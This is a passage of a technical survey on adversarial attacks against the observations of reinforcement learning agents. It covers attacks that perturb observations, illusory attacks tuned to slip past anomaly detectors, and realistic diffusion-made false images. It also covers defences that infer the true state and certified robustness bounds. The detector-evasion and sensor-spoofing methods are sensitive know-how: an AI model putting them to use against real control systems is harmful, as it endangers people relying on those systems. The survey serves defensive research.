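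*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* (Horák and Bosanský, 2019) studies an easier case in between, in which neither player sees the state but each can reconstruct the other's belief. Horák and Bosanský solved games with hundreds of states. Their assumption suits two players that watch the same public signals, but a covert attacker would be unlikely to let the victim see its information.

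### Attackers that can't change direction suddenly

An attacker may need memory simply to obey the rules. Most limits on perturbations apply to each step separately, so a simulated wind can blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that preparing for such implausible changes can make a victim too cautious. They add a second limit. If $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, then

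$$\|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

In most of their tests, $\bar\epsilon$ is one fifth of $\epsilon$, so switching from the largest perturbation in one direction to the largest in the other takes 10 steps. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the second limit has no effect.

The attacker's options now depend on its previous perturbation as well as the true state. The victim sees neither, so Liang and colleagues treat the problem as a partially observable game. A small version would fit the one-sided solver if the game's state included the previous perturbation. For simulated robots they use an approximate method, GRAD, which keeps a growing collection of victims and attackers:

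1. It measures how each victim performs against each attacker and finds an equilibrium of this restricted game, usually a random mixture on each side.
2. It trains a new victim against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the victims' mixture.
3. It adds both to the collection and repeats.

Keeping old opponents counteracts the cycling that can occur in alternating training. In the three-state ring, the victim that trusts its observations and the one that reverses its reactions each earn 100 against a different attacker and 0 against the other. In the equilibrium of the restricted game, each victim is used half the time, which earns 50 against either attacker.

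The mixture also adds a simple kind of memory. Liang and colleagues define each individual policy as a function of the current state or observation, but a victim that draws one policy at the start of an episode and keeps to it has a private memory of which policy it drew, much like the victim that secretly picks one of two sensors.

Across five simulated robots, GRAD performed 45% better on average than the strongest competing method under temporally coupled observation attacks. On Humanoid, a robot with a human-like body, it beat the competing methods by 17% under ordinary attacks on actions and by 40% under temporally coupled ones. The researchers trained a new attacker against each victim and reported the median of 10 training runs.

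The coupled attackers sometimes did more damage than the ordinary ones, even though every coupled attack is also an allowed ordinary attack. Against WocaR-PPO, an existing defence, the trained attacker did the most damage at $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ and became weaker as the researchers loosened the limit. Training had again missed the worst ordinary attack, so the defence's scores under ordinary attacks were too high. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra limit helps training by narrowing the search.

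GRAD's scores may be too high for the same reason. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium in tasks with a fixed length and a fixed number of discrete actions. The robots' actions are continuous, so the proof doesn't cover them. Even where the proof applies, GRAD may have to add an enormous number of policies before it converges.

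## Defences that infer the true state, and attacks that stay consistent with the history

An exact equilibrium gives the victim the best way to use its history, but solvers can find one only in small games. The victim can instead estimate the true state behind each perturbed observation and act on that estimate, which takes less computation.

In practice, the victim can't estimate the true state with Bayes' rule alone, because it doesn't know the attacker's policy $\nu$, and the attacker can change $\nu$ once the victim has settled on a guess. The victim therefore has to base its estimate on something else, such as the limit on the perturbation's size, an assumption about which false observations the attacker prefers, or knowledge of what real observations look like.

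### Keeping every state that fits the history

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use a belief without probabilities. It is the set $M_t$ of all the states the victim could be in. Let $N(\tilde o)$ be the set of states from which the attacker could have sent $\tilde o$. The victim starts with $M_0=N(\tilde o_0)$. After each action $a_t$ and new observation, it keeps only the states that it could have reached and that fit the observation:

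$$M_{t+1}=\{s' : p(s'\mid s,a_t)>0\ \text{for some } s\in M_t\}\;\cap\;N(\tilde o_{t+1})$$

Suppose a victim walks along a corridor of numbered cells, and the attacker can misreport its position by up to two cells. A report of 10 means the victim is in one of cells 8 to 12. It moves one cell to the right, so it must be in one of cells 9 to 13. If the next report is 13, the position must also lie between 11 and 15, which leaves only cells 11, 12 and 13.

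The victim then picks the action with the best worst case over this set:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M_t}Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in true state $s$. The victim can learn it because the simulator reveals the true state during training. If going forward is worth 200 in cells 11 and 12 but leads to a bomb from cell 13, the victim won't go forward until it can rule out cell 13, so a smaller set of possible states makes it less cautious.

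If the size limit and the list of possible transitions are correct, $M_t$ always contains the true state, whatever the attacker does. A Bayesian belief has no such guarantee when readings are forged. However, the victim takes a very unlikely state in $M_t$ as seriously as a likely one. In the tiger problem, no reading rules out either door, so this victim would listen forever.

Sun and Zheng also bound how much return a simpler version, which uses only the current observation, can lose compared with the best policy without an attack. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 19,900 times a quantity that grows with the perturbation limit and with how sharply rewards and transitions differ between nearby states. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful unless that quantity is tiny.

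Computing the exact set is infeasible when states are long vectors. The practical version, BP-DQN, uses a recurrent network to maintain several estimates of the state, which serve as $M_t$. The network learns from episodes with random actions and perturbations. The true state may not be among its estimates, so the exact set's guarantee no longer holds.

BP-DQN still did well in a continuous grid world with gold and a bomb. The table gives the lowest average reward under three attacks, including the learned attack PA-AD. SA-DQN is the value-based counterpart of SA-PPO, and WocaR-DQN is a defence that also estimates the worst-case return.

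| Victim | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN, no defence | 156.5 | −10.7 | −53 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −97.5 | −100 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 147 | 114 |

Each average covers only 10 episodes, and the average of 114 has a standard deviation just as large, but the gap is too wide to be luck. Both parts of the method mattered at the larger limit under PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradients to find a harmful perturbation. Planning for the worst case without the history scored −71, acting on a single estimated state scored 45.7, and the combination scored 176.

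These attacks didn't exploit the victim's belief, so the true worst case may be lower. Sun and Zheng leave open how to build an attacker that does exploit it.

### Cleaning up images

For images, Sun and Zheng instead use the fact that changing every pixel slightly almost always produces a picture that the game could never display. A diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into realistic ones, can move such a picture back towards the real ones. Their method, DP-DQN, generates several cleaned-up versions of the current image and chooses the action with the best worst case across them.

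Defenders can use DP-DQN without knowing the attacker's limit. One agent, trained with changes of at most 1 brightness step out of 255, also withstood changes of up to 15 steps. Under PA-AD at that larger limit, it scored 19.3 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, while SA-DQN scored −20. In Freeway it scored 28.8 and SA-DQN scored 0. Without an attack, the defence lowered scores modestly in Pong (19.9 instead of 21) and more in Freeway (28.8 instead of 34).

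Almost all of this protection in Pong comes from cleaning the images. An ordinary DQN victim that acted on one cleaned image scored 18.8, while a victim that planned for the worst without cleaning scored −21. So the result depends heavily on the false images looking unlike real ones.

### Adversarial counterfactual error

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, keep probabilities in the belief and base them on what an attacker would want. They start by comparing two situations in which the victim receives $\tilde o$ and follows the same policy. If there is no attacker, $\tilde o$ is the true state and the expected return is $V(\tilde o)$. If there is one, the true state is uncertain and the expected return is $U(b)$, where $b$ is the belief. The adversarial counterfactual error is the difference:

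$$V(\tilde o)-U(b)$$

If a driving policy has an expected return of 100 from the car's apparent position, but an average of 70 over the positions the car might really be in, the error is 30. A victim that keeps this error small loses little return when an attacker falsifies its observations.

Calculating $U(b)$ requires a model of the environment and the attacker. Belaire and colleagues therefore use a substitute, the cumulative error $\delta$, which adds up the differences in reward along the way:

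$$\delta(\tilde o,b)=R(\tilde o,a)-\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\delta(\tilde o',b')\big]$$

They prove that $\delta$ differs from the true error by at most $\gamma K\Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the highest value of any state and $\Xi$, between 0 and 1, limits how much the attack can change the probabilities of the next observation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound can be as large as $9{,}900\,\Xi$, although the error can't exceed 100. The bound also treats any two different outcomes as completely different, however close they are, so for a robot with predictable physics, a tiny change in position can make $\Xi$ equal to 1. A second version of the theorem uses the distance between outcomes, which suits robots better.

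The belief in the practical method uses only the current observation. Its simpler form, A2B, gives more weight to nearby states in which the victim would have acted very differently, since an attacker gains most from hiding those. The stronger form, A3B, also asks whether the attacker had a better option. For each candidate state $s$, it computes

$$z(s)=\frac{D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde o),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)}{D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s)),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)},\qquad b(s)\propto e^{z(s)}$$

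where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\nu(s)$ is a strong attack computed from $s$. If $\tilde o$ changes the victim's behaviour about as much as the best attack from $s$ would, the score is near 1. If a much more disruptive false observation was available from $s$, the score is near 0 and $s$ is a less likely origin.

The resulting belief gives more probability to suspicious states but is fairly flat. If $\nu(s)$ is the most disruptive option, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no candidate can have more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another. With only two candidates, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.

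During PPO training, Belaire and colleagues subtract $\lambda\delta$ from each action's advantage, where $\delta$ is the action's cumulative error and $\lambda=0.2$. The advantage is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the victim's average. An action with an advantage of 0.05 and a cumulative error of 0.4 gets 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.03, so the victim learns to avoid it. Their DQN version subtracts $\lambda\delta$ from each action's estimated value. The method doesn't train an attacker.

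Once trained, the PPO victim is a memoryless network that computes no belief when it acts. On HalfCheetah, A3B scored 5538 without an attack, 4986 under MAD and 5110 under PGD. The undefended victim scored 5794, 1491 and −27 in the same three conditions. The table gives scores under PA-AD, an attack that plans ahead. Protected is a recurrent defence that keeps several policies and can learn which to use over as many as 800 episodes against the same attacker.

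| Victim | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, no defence | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4148 | 3895 | 2387 | 2779 |
| A3B | 4478 | 4931 | 2580 | 3205 |
| Protected, no adaptation | 2331 | 4480 | 2210 | 3103 |
| Protected, with adaptation | 4411 | 5803 | 2896 | 4312 |

A3B does best among the victims that can't adapt. When Protected can adapt, it beats A3B on three of the four robots, but Belaire and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can't spend hundreds of episodes learning about its attacker. They trained each PA-AD attacker for only 500 episodes, so longer training might produce more damaging attacks.

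The gains extend to other tasks. In the Atari game RoadRunner, A3B scored 41,001 under MAD and 42,645 under PGD, compared with 29,090 and 27,150 for the same group's earlier regret-based method. In a motorway driving simulator, it scored 23.2 and 22.6, while the undefended victim scored 13.6 and 15.2.

Adding memory made little difference. A version with an LSTM and a belief over the last two states raised HalfCheetah's score under MAD from 4986 to 5002, well within the noise. This isn't strong evidence against using the history, because the two-state belief doesn't account for whether the second state could have followed the first. It also covers pairs of states, so 10 candidates for each observation become 100 combinations.

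### Smoothing, worst-case training and inference

Smoothing the policy works well when the same action is right in nearby states, but not when one cell is safe and the next contains a bomb. Training against a learned attacker, as ATLA does, lets the victim act differently in neighbouring states, but the defence then depends on which attackers it was trained against. A victim that infers the true state can tell neighbouring states apart when the history or the attacker's likely motives provide evidence.

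| Defence | Response to a perturbed observation | Main assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, SA-DQN | Keep the action stable | Perturbations are small |
| ATLA | Use what worked against the training attacker | The real attacker behaves similarly |
| A3B | Avoid actions that look better than they probably are | The attacker makes small changes that greatly alter the action |
| BP-DQN | Plan for the worst state that fits the history | Perturbations stay within a known limit |
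| DP-DQN | Clean the image, then plan for the worst result | False images look unlike real ones |

None of these assumptions limits what the attacker sees. In tests, the attacker can generally see the true state and knows the victim's policy. The defences therefore don't depend on hiding either one, but they do need a clean environment for training.

### When the false observations fit together

In the corridor example, the set of possible positions shrank because the reports jumped by three cells when the victim moved one. An attacker that always adds two to the position causes no such jump. If the victim starts in cell 10, it sees 12, 13 and 14 as it walks, and five positions remain possible at every step. Planning for the worst of these five still offers some protection because the true position is among them, but the history no longer narrows them down.

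*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers whose main limit is the risk of detection. The attacker draws each observation from $\nu(\tilde o_t\mid s_t,h_t)$, where $s_t$ is the true state and $h_t$ contains the victim's earlier observations and actions. It needs the state to tell which observations would harm the victim, and the history to tell which would look normal.

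Let $\rho(\tau)$ be the probability that the victim experiences the sequence of observations and actions $\tau$ without an attack, and $\rho_\nu(\tau)$ the probability with one. A perfect illusory attack lowers the victim's return while keeping the two distributions identical. An ε-illusory attack allows a small difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\rho}\left[\log\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right]\le\epsilon$$

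The $\epsilon$ here limits the statistical difference between whole episodes and has nothing to do with the size of each perturbation.

A simple example shows the trade-off. At each step, a hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.6, and the victim earns a reward for matching it. The victim does this by copying a sensor's report. An attacker that reverses every report makes the victim wrong every time, but ones then appear 40% of the time instead of 60%, which the victim will eventually notice. To keep the frequency at 60%, the attacker can report every 0 as 1 and two thirds of the 1s as 0. The victim is then right 20% of the time and can't detect the attack from the reports. If both values were equally likely, the attacker could reverse every report without being detected.

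A small $\epsilon$ makes detection hard for any method. By Pinsker's inequality, a detector's success rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. If $\epsilon=0.02$ and 3% of normal episodes set off an alarm, at most 13% of attacked ones will. But evidence accumulates over episodes, so an imperfect attack becomes easier to detect the longer it goes on.

Perfect illusory attacks don't always exist. If the victim always starts in the same known state and its actions have fully predictable results, only the true observations match what it should expect.

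Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove a POMDP correspondence theorem, which extends Zhang and colleagues' 2021 lemma to attackers that use the history. The victim again faces a POMDP, but the hidden state now contains the whole history of true states, observations and actions, and the observation function returns the latest false observation.

The theorem makes the problem well defined but not easy. With 100 true states, 4 actions and 100 observations, the construction has $40{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{46}$, possible histories after 10 steps, too many to search even for a victim that knew the attacker's policy. The one-sided solver used by Kaplowitz and colleagues avoids listing histories, but it doesn't directly fit an illusory attacker, because it limits the attacker state by state and an illusory attacker's limit applies to the probability of whole episodes.

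### How well the attacks hide

Franzmeyer and colleagues gave victims a detector that had learned how each environment normally behaves, and tuned it to flag about 3% of normal episodes. The ordinary attack in the table is a learned SA-MDP attack that ignores the risk of detection. It had the same size limit as the ε-illusory attack, and the perfect attack had a looser limit.

| | No attack | Ordinary attack | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
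|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CartPole: return | 500 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 30.1 |
| CartPole: detected | 3.2% | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Pendulum: return | −189 | −1387 | −980 | −1205 |
| Pendulum: detected | 3.2% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| HalfCheetah: return | 2595 | −1644 | −241 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah: detected | 3.1% | 100% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Hopper: return | 958 | −762 | −261 | 679 |
| Hopper: detected | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

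An attack that stays hidden usually does less damage than an ordinary one. The difference is small in CartPole and large in Hopper, where the perfect attack leaves the victim with 71% of its normal return. An ordinary attack may still be the worse choice for the attacker if detection lets the victim shut down safely.

The detection rates for the ε-illusory attacks apply only to this detector, and other detectors might do better. The training approximated the KL divergence by penalising observations that differed from what the environment would normally produce next. On HalfCheetah, the attack set off fewer alarms than normal episodes did, so it didn't imitate them exactly. A detector that also looked for unusually regular behaviour might catch it.

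Ten people who watched short clips judged 34% of the normal ones suspicious, compared with 32% of those with an ε-illusory attack and 81% of those with the ordinary attack. This is good evidence that the ordinary attack is easier to see, but the group was too small to establish that illusory attacks look no different from normal behaviour.

Existing defences offered little protection against large perturbations, even when the attacker didn't try to avoid detection. At the larger of the two perturbation limits tested, ATLA reduced the damage by 8% on average, and randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the victim's inputs, reduced it by 15%. Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't test a defence that keeps a belief about the true state.

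### Denoising against realistic false images

Illusory attacks worked on short lists of sensor readings, but *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes them as impractical for images. Its own attack, SHIFT, requires false images to look realistic instead of limiting how much the pixels change. The SHIFT-O version keeps these images consistent with what has really happened, while SHIFT-I keeps them consistent with what the victim has already seen. In a driving example, SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian from the road ahead, and SHIFT-I makes it look as if the car has already passed the crossing.

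The tests included DP-DQN and DMBP, a defence that uses recent observations to reconstruct the current one. "No attack" is the score of an undefended victim.

| | No attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −116.4 | −303.0 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
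| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

DP-DQN scored 29.0 in Freeway under PA-AD with changes of up to 15 brightness steps, so the cleaning works against noise. But if the attack has removed a pedestrian and left a realistic empty road, the cleaning has no noise to remove. The Freeway score of 10.6 is especially bad because it is half the roughly 21 that Sun and Zheng found an agent can earn by ignoring the screen and always moving forward.

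SHIFT-I did more damage than SHIFT-O to both defences in all four environments. Against the undefended victim in Freeway, SHIFT-O did more damage, with a return of 1.2 compared with 12.2 under SHIFT-I. This suggests that consistency with the victim's own history matters most when a defence tries to correct the image. DMBP reconstructs the current state from earlier observations, and under SHIFT-I those observations are also false.

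In Doom, when the attacker actively steered the victim in only a quarter of the steps, DMBP still earned 65.4 under SHIFT-O but fell to −256 under SHIFT-I. The comparison isn't quite equal, because SHIFT-O shows the true image at the other steps, while SHIFT-I continues the false sequence of images.

Denoisers can learn to undo a known kind of change. After training on rotated and shifted images, DMBP's diffusion model scored 20.0 in Pong against a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 against a shift. It isn't clear that similar training would help against the SHIFT attack, since it could turn many different true scenes into the same realistic false image.

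SHIFT also evaded two detectors that look for unusual changes between consecutive frames, although both detectors caught all the pixel attacks with the larger limit. These detectors are a weak test of consistency, because removing a small pedestrian barely changes the image. A detector designed to flag pedestrians that vanish might still catch SHIFT-O.

### What the attacker needs, and what a trusted sensor can restore

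These results depend on attackers with extensive knowledge. The illusory attackers had access to the transition function of the unattacked environment and could see the victim's observations and actions. SHIFT's attacker even knows the victim's defences. It also takes about 0.2 seconds to produce an image, which is too slow for a game running at 60 frames per second.

In the perfect attacks on the four control tasks, the attacker needed the true state only at the start, because the victim saw a simulated episode that began from a mirror image of the real starting state. After that, the attacker needed an accurate simulator, the victim's actions and complete control of the sensors. Such a simulator is harder to build for images. *CIVA* (2026) adapts the idea to image-based agents as a comparison attack, but its version keeps each frame close to a predicted clean frame and doesn't try to match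 the probability of whole episodes.

Complete control of the sensors is the easiest of these requirements to deny an attacker. Franzmeyer and colleagues call for observation channels that an attacker can't alter, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a single true observation can expose SHIFT-I. A reward signal that the attacker can't forge would also help, because the victim would see that its rewards didn't match its observations.

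A trusted reading has to arrive in time, though. Under the perfect attack in CartPole, the pole falls after about 30 steps. If a trusted reading arrives with probability 5% at each step, the chance that none arrives within 30 steps is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. The reading must also measure something that the false observations misreport. A trusted sensor that measures how far the pole leans, but not in which direction, can't initially distinguish the real pole from its mirror image.

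## Guarantees against attackers that adapt to the history

A victim's score under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case value. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no attacker within a stated budget can bring the victim's expected return below a certain number. Some certificates instead prove that no such attacker can make the victim enter an unsafe state.

Scores measured under attack can greatly overstate an agent's robustness. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) trained Atari agents that add random noise to their own observations before acting. Under a PGD attack, the agents scored 32.0 in Freeway and 17,740 in RoadRunner, compared with 34.0 and 47,480 without an attack. An attack that accounted for the added noise reduced the scores to 6.6 and 0. Attacks that ignore the agent's memory can inflate scores in the same way. No new attack can overturn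 a certificate whose assumptions hold, but the certified return may be too low to be useful.

### Why proofs for image classifiers don't carry over

The best-known certificates for image classifiers use randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and picks the most common label. The noisy copies of the original and attacked images form two bell curves of the same shape, with centres no further apart than the attacker's budget allows. Because the curves overlap, a label that is very likely for one image can't be very unlikely for the other.

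In reinforcement learning, the attacker perturbs observations one after another and sees what happens in between. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses a two-step episode to show why this breaks the smoothing proof. The victim adds noise to its first observation and acts on the result, so its action reveals something about the noise. The attacker might then push the second observation up if the first noise was high and down if it was low. The joint distribution of the two noisy observations is then no longer a shifted copy of the original bell curve, because the attacker has moved different parts of it in different directions.

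### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues' method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation, both in training and afterwards. The attacker has a single budget $B$ for the whole episode. If $\delta_t$ is its perturbation at step $t$, then

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le B$$

The attacker can spread this budget out or save it for important moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong.

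Suppose that without an attack the smoothed victim achieves some outcome, such as winning, with probability at least $p$. Under any allowed attack, it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This is how the guarantee shrinks as the budget grows:

| Chance of winning without an attack | $B=0.5\sigma$ | $B=\sigma$ | $B=2\sigma$ | $B=3\sigma$ |
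|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |

More noise makes $B/\sigma$ smaller, but it also makes the victim play worse, which lowers $p$.

The formula is the same as for a single image, but the proof uses a new, adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two probability distributions apart. Kumar and colleagues first show that the attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, then work backwards through the episode. Given everything up to a certain step, the remaining noise follows a normal distribution. The worst possible damage then depends only on how far the attacker can shift that distribution, so the attacker can use its remaining budget one step earlier without doing less damage. Repeating the argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, before there is any noise to react to.

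No combination of victim and environment can do worse than the one in which altering only the first frame does the most harm. This worst case occurs in a one-step game where the victim wins if its first noisy reading is below a threshold. There, the attacker can reduce the chance of winning to exactly the value in the formula, so a better guarantee would need extra assumptions about the victim or the environment. In a particular game such as Pong, the best attack may still alter later frames.

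To certify a return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of reaching each level of return and add up the results. Suppose the victim can earn only 0, 100 or 200, and earns at least 100 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.90. Its expected return is 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.90 = 189. With $B=\sigma$, the formula lowers the two probabilities to about 0.91 and 0.61, so the certified return is about 91 + 61 = 152.

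The probabilities come from 10,000 test episodes, and the resulting bounds hold with 95% confidence. Because the sample is finite, even a victim that wins every test episode has a lower bound of only about 99.97% on its winning probability, which guarantees that it wins at least 67% of the time at $B=3\sigma$.

### Memory is free, but length is not

The proof treats the victim and environment together as one system, and that system doesn't need to be Markov. The victim can therefore use a window, a recurrent network or any other memory. The attacker may use the true state and all earlier observations, actions and noise, which are normally enough to recompute the victim's memory state. The only thing it must not see before choosing its perturbation is the current step's noise.

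Kumar and colleagues tested only frame stacks, mostly of four or five frames. The attacker could perturb each frame once, when it first arrived, and the altered frame then stayed in the stack. In CartPole, where one frame contains the whole state, an undefended agent with five frames was much more vulnerable than one with a single frame. Kumar and colleagues suspect this is because the network has 20 inputs exposed to attack instead of four.

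Long episodes are a bigger problem for the certificate than memory. In a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the certified return was higher than an undefended agent's measured return under attack. In the full game, which ends when one side scores 21 goals, it was not. The formula allows for environments where one early mistake ruins everything that follows, but Pong nearly resets after each goal. The certificate does not account for the fact that spoiling 21 similar rounds takes $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$ times the budget needed to spoil one.

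Length also matters when comparing certificates with ordinary attack tests, which usually limit each step separately. A limit of $\epsilon$ per step over $H$ steps can add up to $B=\epsilon\sqrt H$. If an attacker can change every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 1/255 of the range from black to white, then $\epsilon$ = 84/255 ≈ 0.33 per frame. Over 100 frames, about one round of Pong, $B$ can reach 3.3. To keep $B=\sigma$, the victim would have to add noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full range from black to white.

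Later work has achieved higher certified returns. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the whole distribution of returns at once instead of one level at a time. This gives higher certified returns in Freeway, though the advantage shrinks as the noise increases. *ReCePS* also certifies victims against attackers that change a limited number of actions. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains the victim to have a larger certified budget, while a second network that learns in the ordinary way helps it keep playing well. This can as much as double the certified return, but the method assumes that the victim sees the full state and has a fixed list of actions.

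### Following every action an attacker could cause

When the limit applies to each step separately, a computer can find every action the attacker could cause in each state and follow where each one leads. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for environments without randomness. It averages the victim's value estimates over noisy inputs, then calculates how large a perturbation must be before the victim's second choice, third choice and so on become possible. The search builds a tree of every episode the attacker could cause, and the lowest return in the tree is the certificate.

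The tree in *CROP* already contains every action that an adaptive attacker could cause, although Mu and colleagues describe *CROP* as limited to attackers that don't adapt. Their description is fair for its other bounds, which treat the perturbations as a list fixed in advance. However, the victim has no memory beyond its current input.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, bring the tree search to POMDPs and certify safety instead of return. Their environments are also free of randomness. The true state contains quantities such as the positions of cars, and the observation is an image. Safety depends on the true state: in the driving tests, a state is unsafe if the victim has crashed or is within one unit of distance of another vehicle. The victim uses one network to estimate the state from the image and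 another to choose an action from that estimate. The search works as follows:

1. It simulates the victim without an attack from a known starting state. If this run is unsafe, there is nothing to certify.
2. At each state, it calculates how far a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ could move the victim's estimate, and which actions could result.
3. It simulates each of these actions and continues from the new states up to a chosen number of steps.
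4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it certifies $\epsilon$ and tries a larger value.

If step 2 never misses a possible action, the certificate holds for every attacker within the limit, including one that sees the true state and the whole history. If step 2 also never includes an impossible action, the certified limit is within one increment of the true limit.

In three driving scenarios, the search explored less than 5% of the full tree when looking five steps ahead and less than 0.001% when looking 15 steps ahead. This makes it practical, but a small tree doesn't mean the victim is safe, because the search also stops as soon as it finds an unsafe state. Victims with standard adversarial training or none had no meaningful certificate. The most consistent results came from training the victim against calculated bounds on its networks' outputs, with extra training for the state estimator.

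### What a longer history costs

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik assume that the victim uses only its latest observation, and write that extending the method to finite histories "is straightforward". Keeping the certificate valid in that extension is straightforward, but keeping it tight is harder.

The simplest extension to a window of $k$ observations lets each one vary by up to $\epsilon$ and calculates which actions could result. The calculation has $k$ times as many uncertain inputs, so it is likely to include more actions, and each extra action adds a branch to the search. If two actions are possible at each step instead of one, a 15-step search grows from one path to 32,768 paths. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik capped their search at 500 nodes.

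This extension also does not keep track of the attacker's earlier changes. Suppose the true reading is always 0 and the attacker can change each reading by up to 1. The victim swerves left if its last two readings add up to more than 1.5 and right if they add up to less than −1.5. An attacker can cause either swerve, but not a left swerve followed immediately by a right one. The left swerve requires the newest reading to be above 0.5, and the right swerve at the next step requires that same reading to be below −0.5. The extension lets that reading take different values at the two steps, so it allows the sequence. If only that sequence leads to a crash, the search fails to certify the victim, even though it is safe.

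An exact search would have to track, on every branch, which false observations could have caused all the actions so far. It also couldn't reuse results when two branches reach the same true state, because the victim's memory might differ between them.

Recurrent victims are harder still because their histories have no fixed length, so the search would have to carry a set of possible hidden vectors from step to step. Suppose each new observation adds an amount $u$ to the width of this set, and each memory update multiplies the existing width by $\lambda$. After 15 steps, the width is about $2u$ if $\lambda=0.5$, $15u$ if $\lambda=1$ and $72u$ if $\lambda=1.2$. For anything the victim must remember for long, $\lambda$ has to be close to 1, like an LSTM's forget gate, and the calculation may use a larger value because it overestimates the uncertainty at each update. Policy smoothing avoids this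 problem because it counts how often outcomes occur, which doesn't require analyzing the memory.

### Certificates for risk-sensitive return

An expected return can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* instead certifies

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

where $R$ is the return of an episode and a more negative $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. At $\beta=-0.6$, a certain return of 1 is worth 1, but an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth only 0.72.

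The method builds on *ReCePS*. It replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search. This set contains all probability distributions over episodes that are close enough to the distribution without an attack. The certificate is the lowest value in this set. The method estimates it from sampled episodes with 99% confidence.

To decide how close is close enough, both papers assume that the attacker uses its whole budget on the first observation. Kumar and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for their budget, and their theorem limits how much an attack can change the probability of any event. That justifies the assumption when the budget limits the ordinary distance ($\ell_2$) or the sum of all absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the two cases in the 2026 experiments. The same reasoning extends the certificate to victims with memory, although the paper's own model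 has a memoryless victim that sees the state. The assumption isn't safe for every budget the paper allows. If the budget limits the sum of the fourth powers of the changes, an attacker that spreads it over 100 steps can shift the observations about three times as far, in ordinary distance, as one that uses it all at once.

The experiments cover Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine that wears out, with noise of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Victims trained to avoid risk generally had higher certificates than victims trained on expected return, especially at large budgets, even when the certificate was for expected return. In Lunar Lander, certificates improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

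One possible explanation is that a risk-averse victim repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the reported wear is less likely to prevent a needed repair. Repairing the machine costs 2 before it breaks down and 5 afterwards. At −0.8, the victim repairs it so early that the cost outweighs the benefit.

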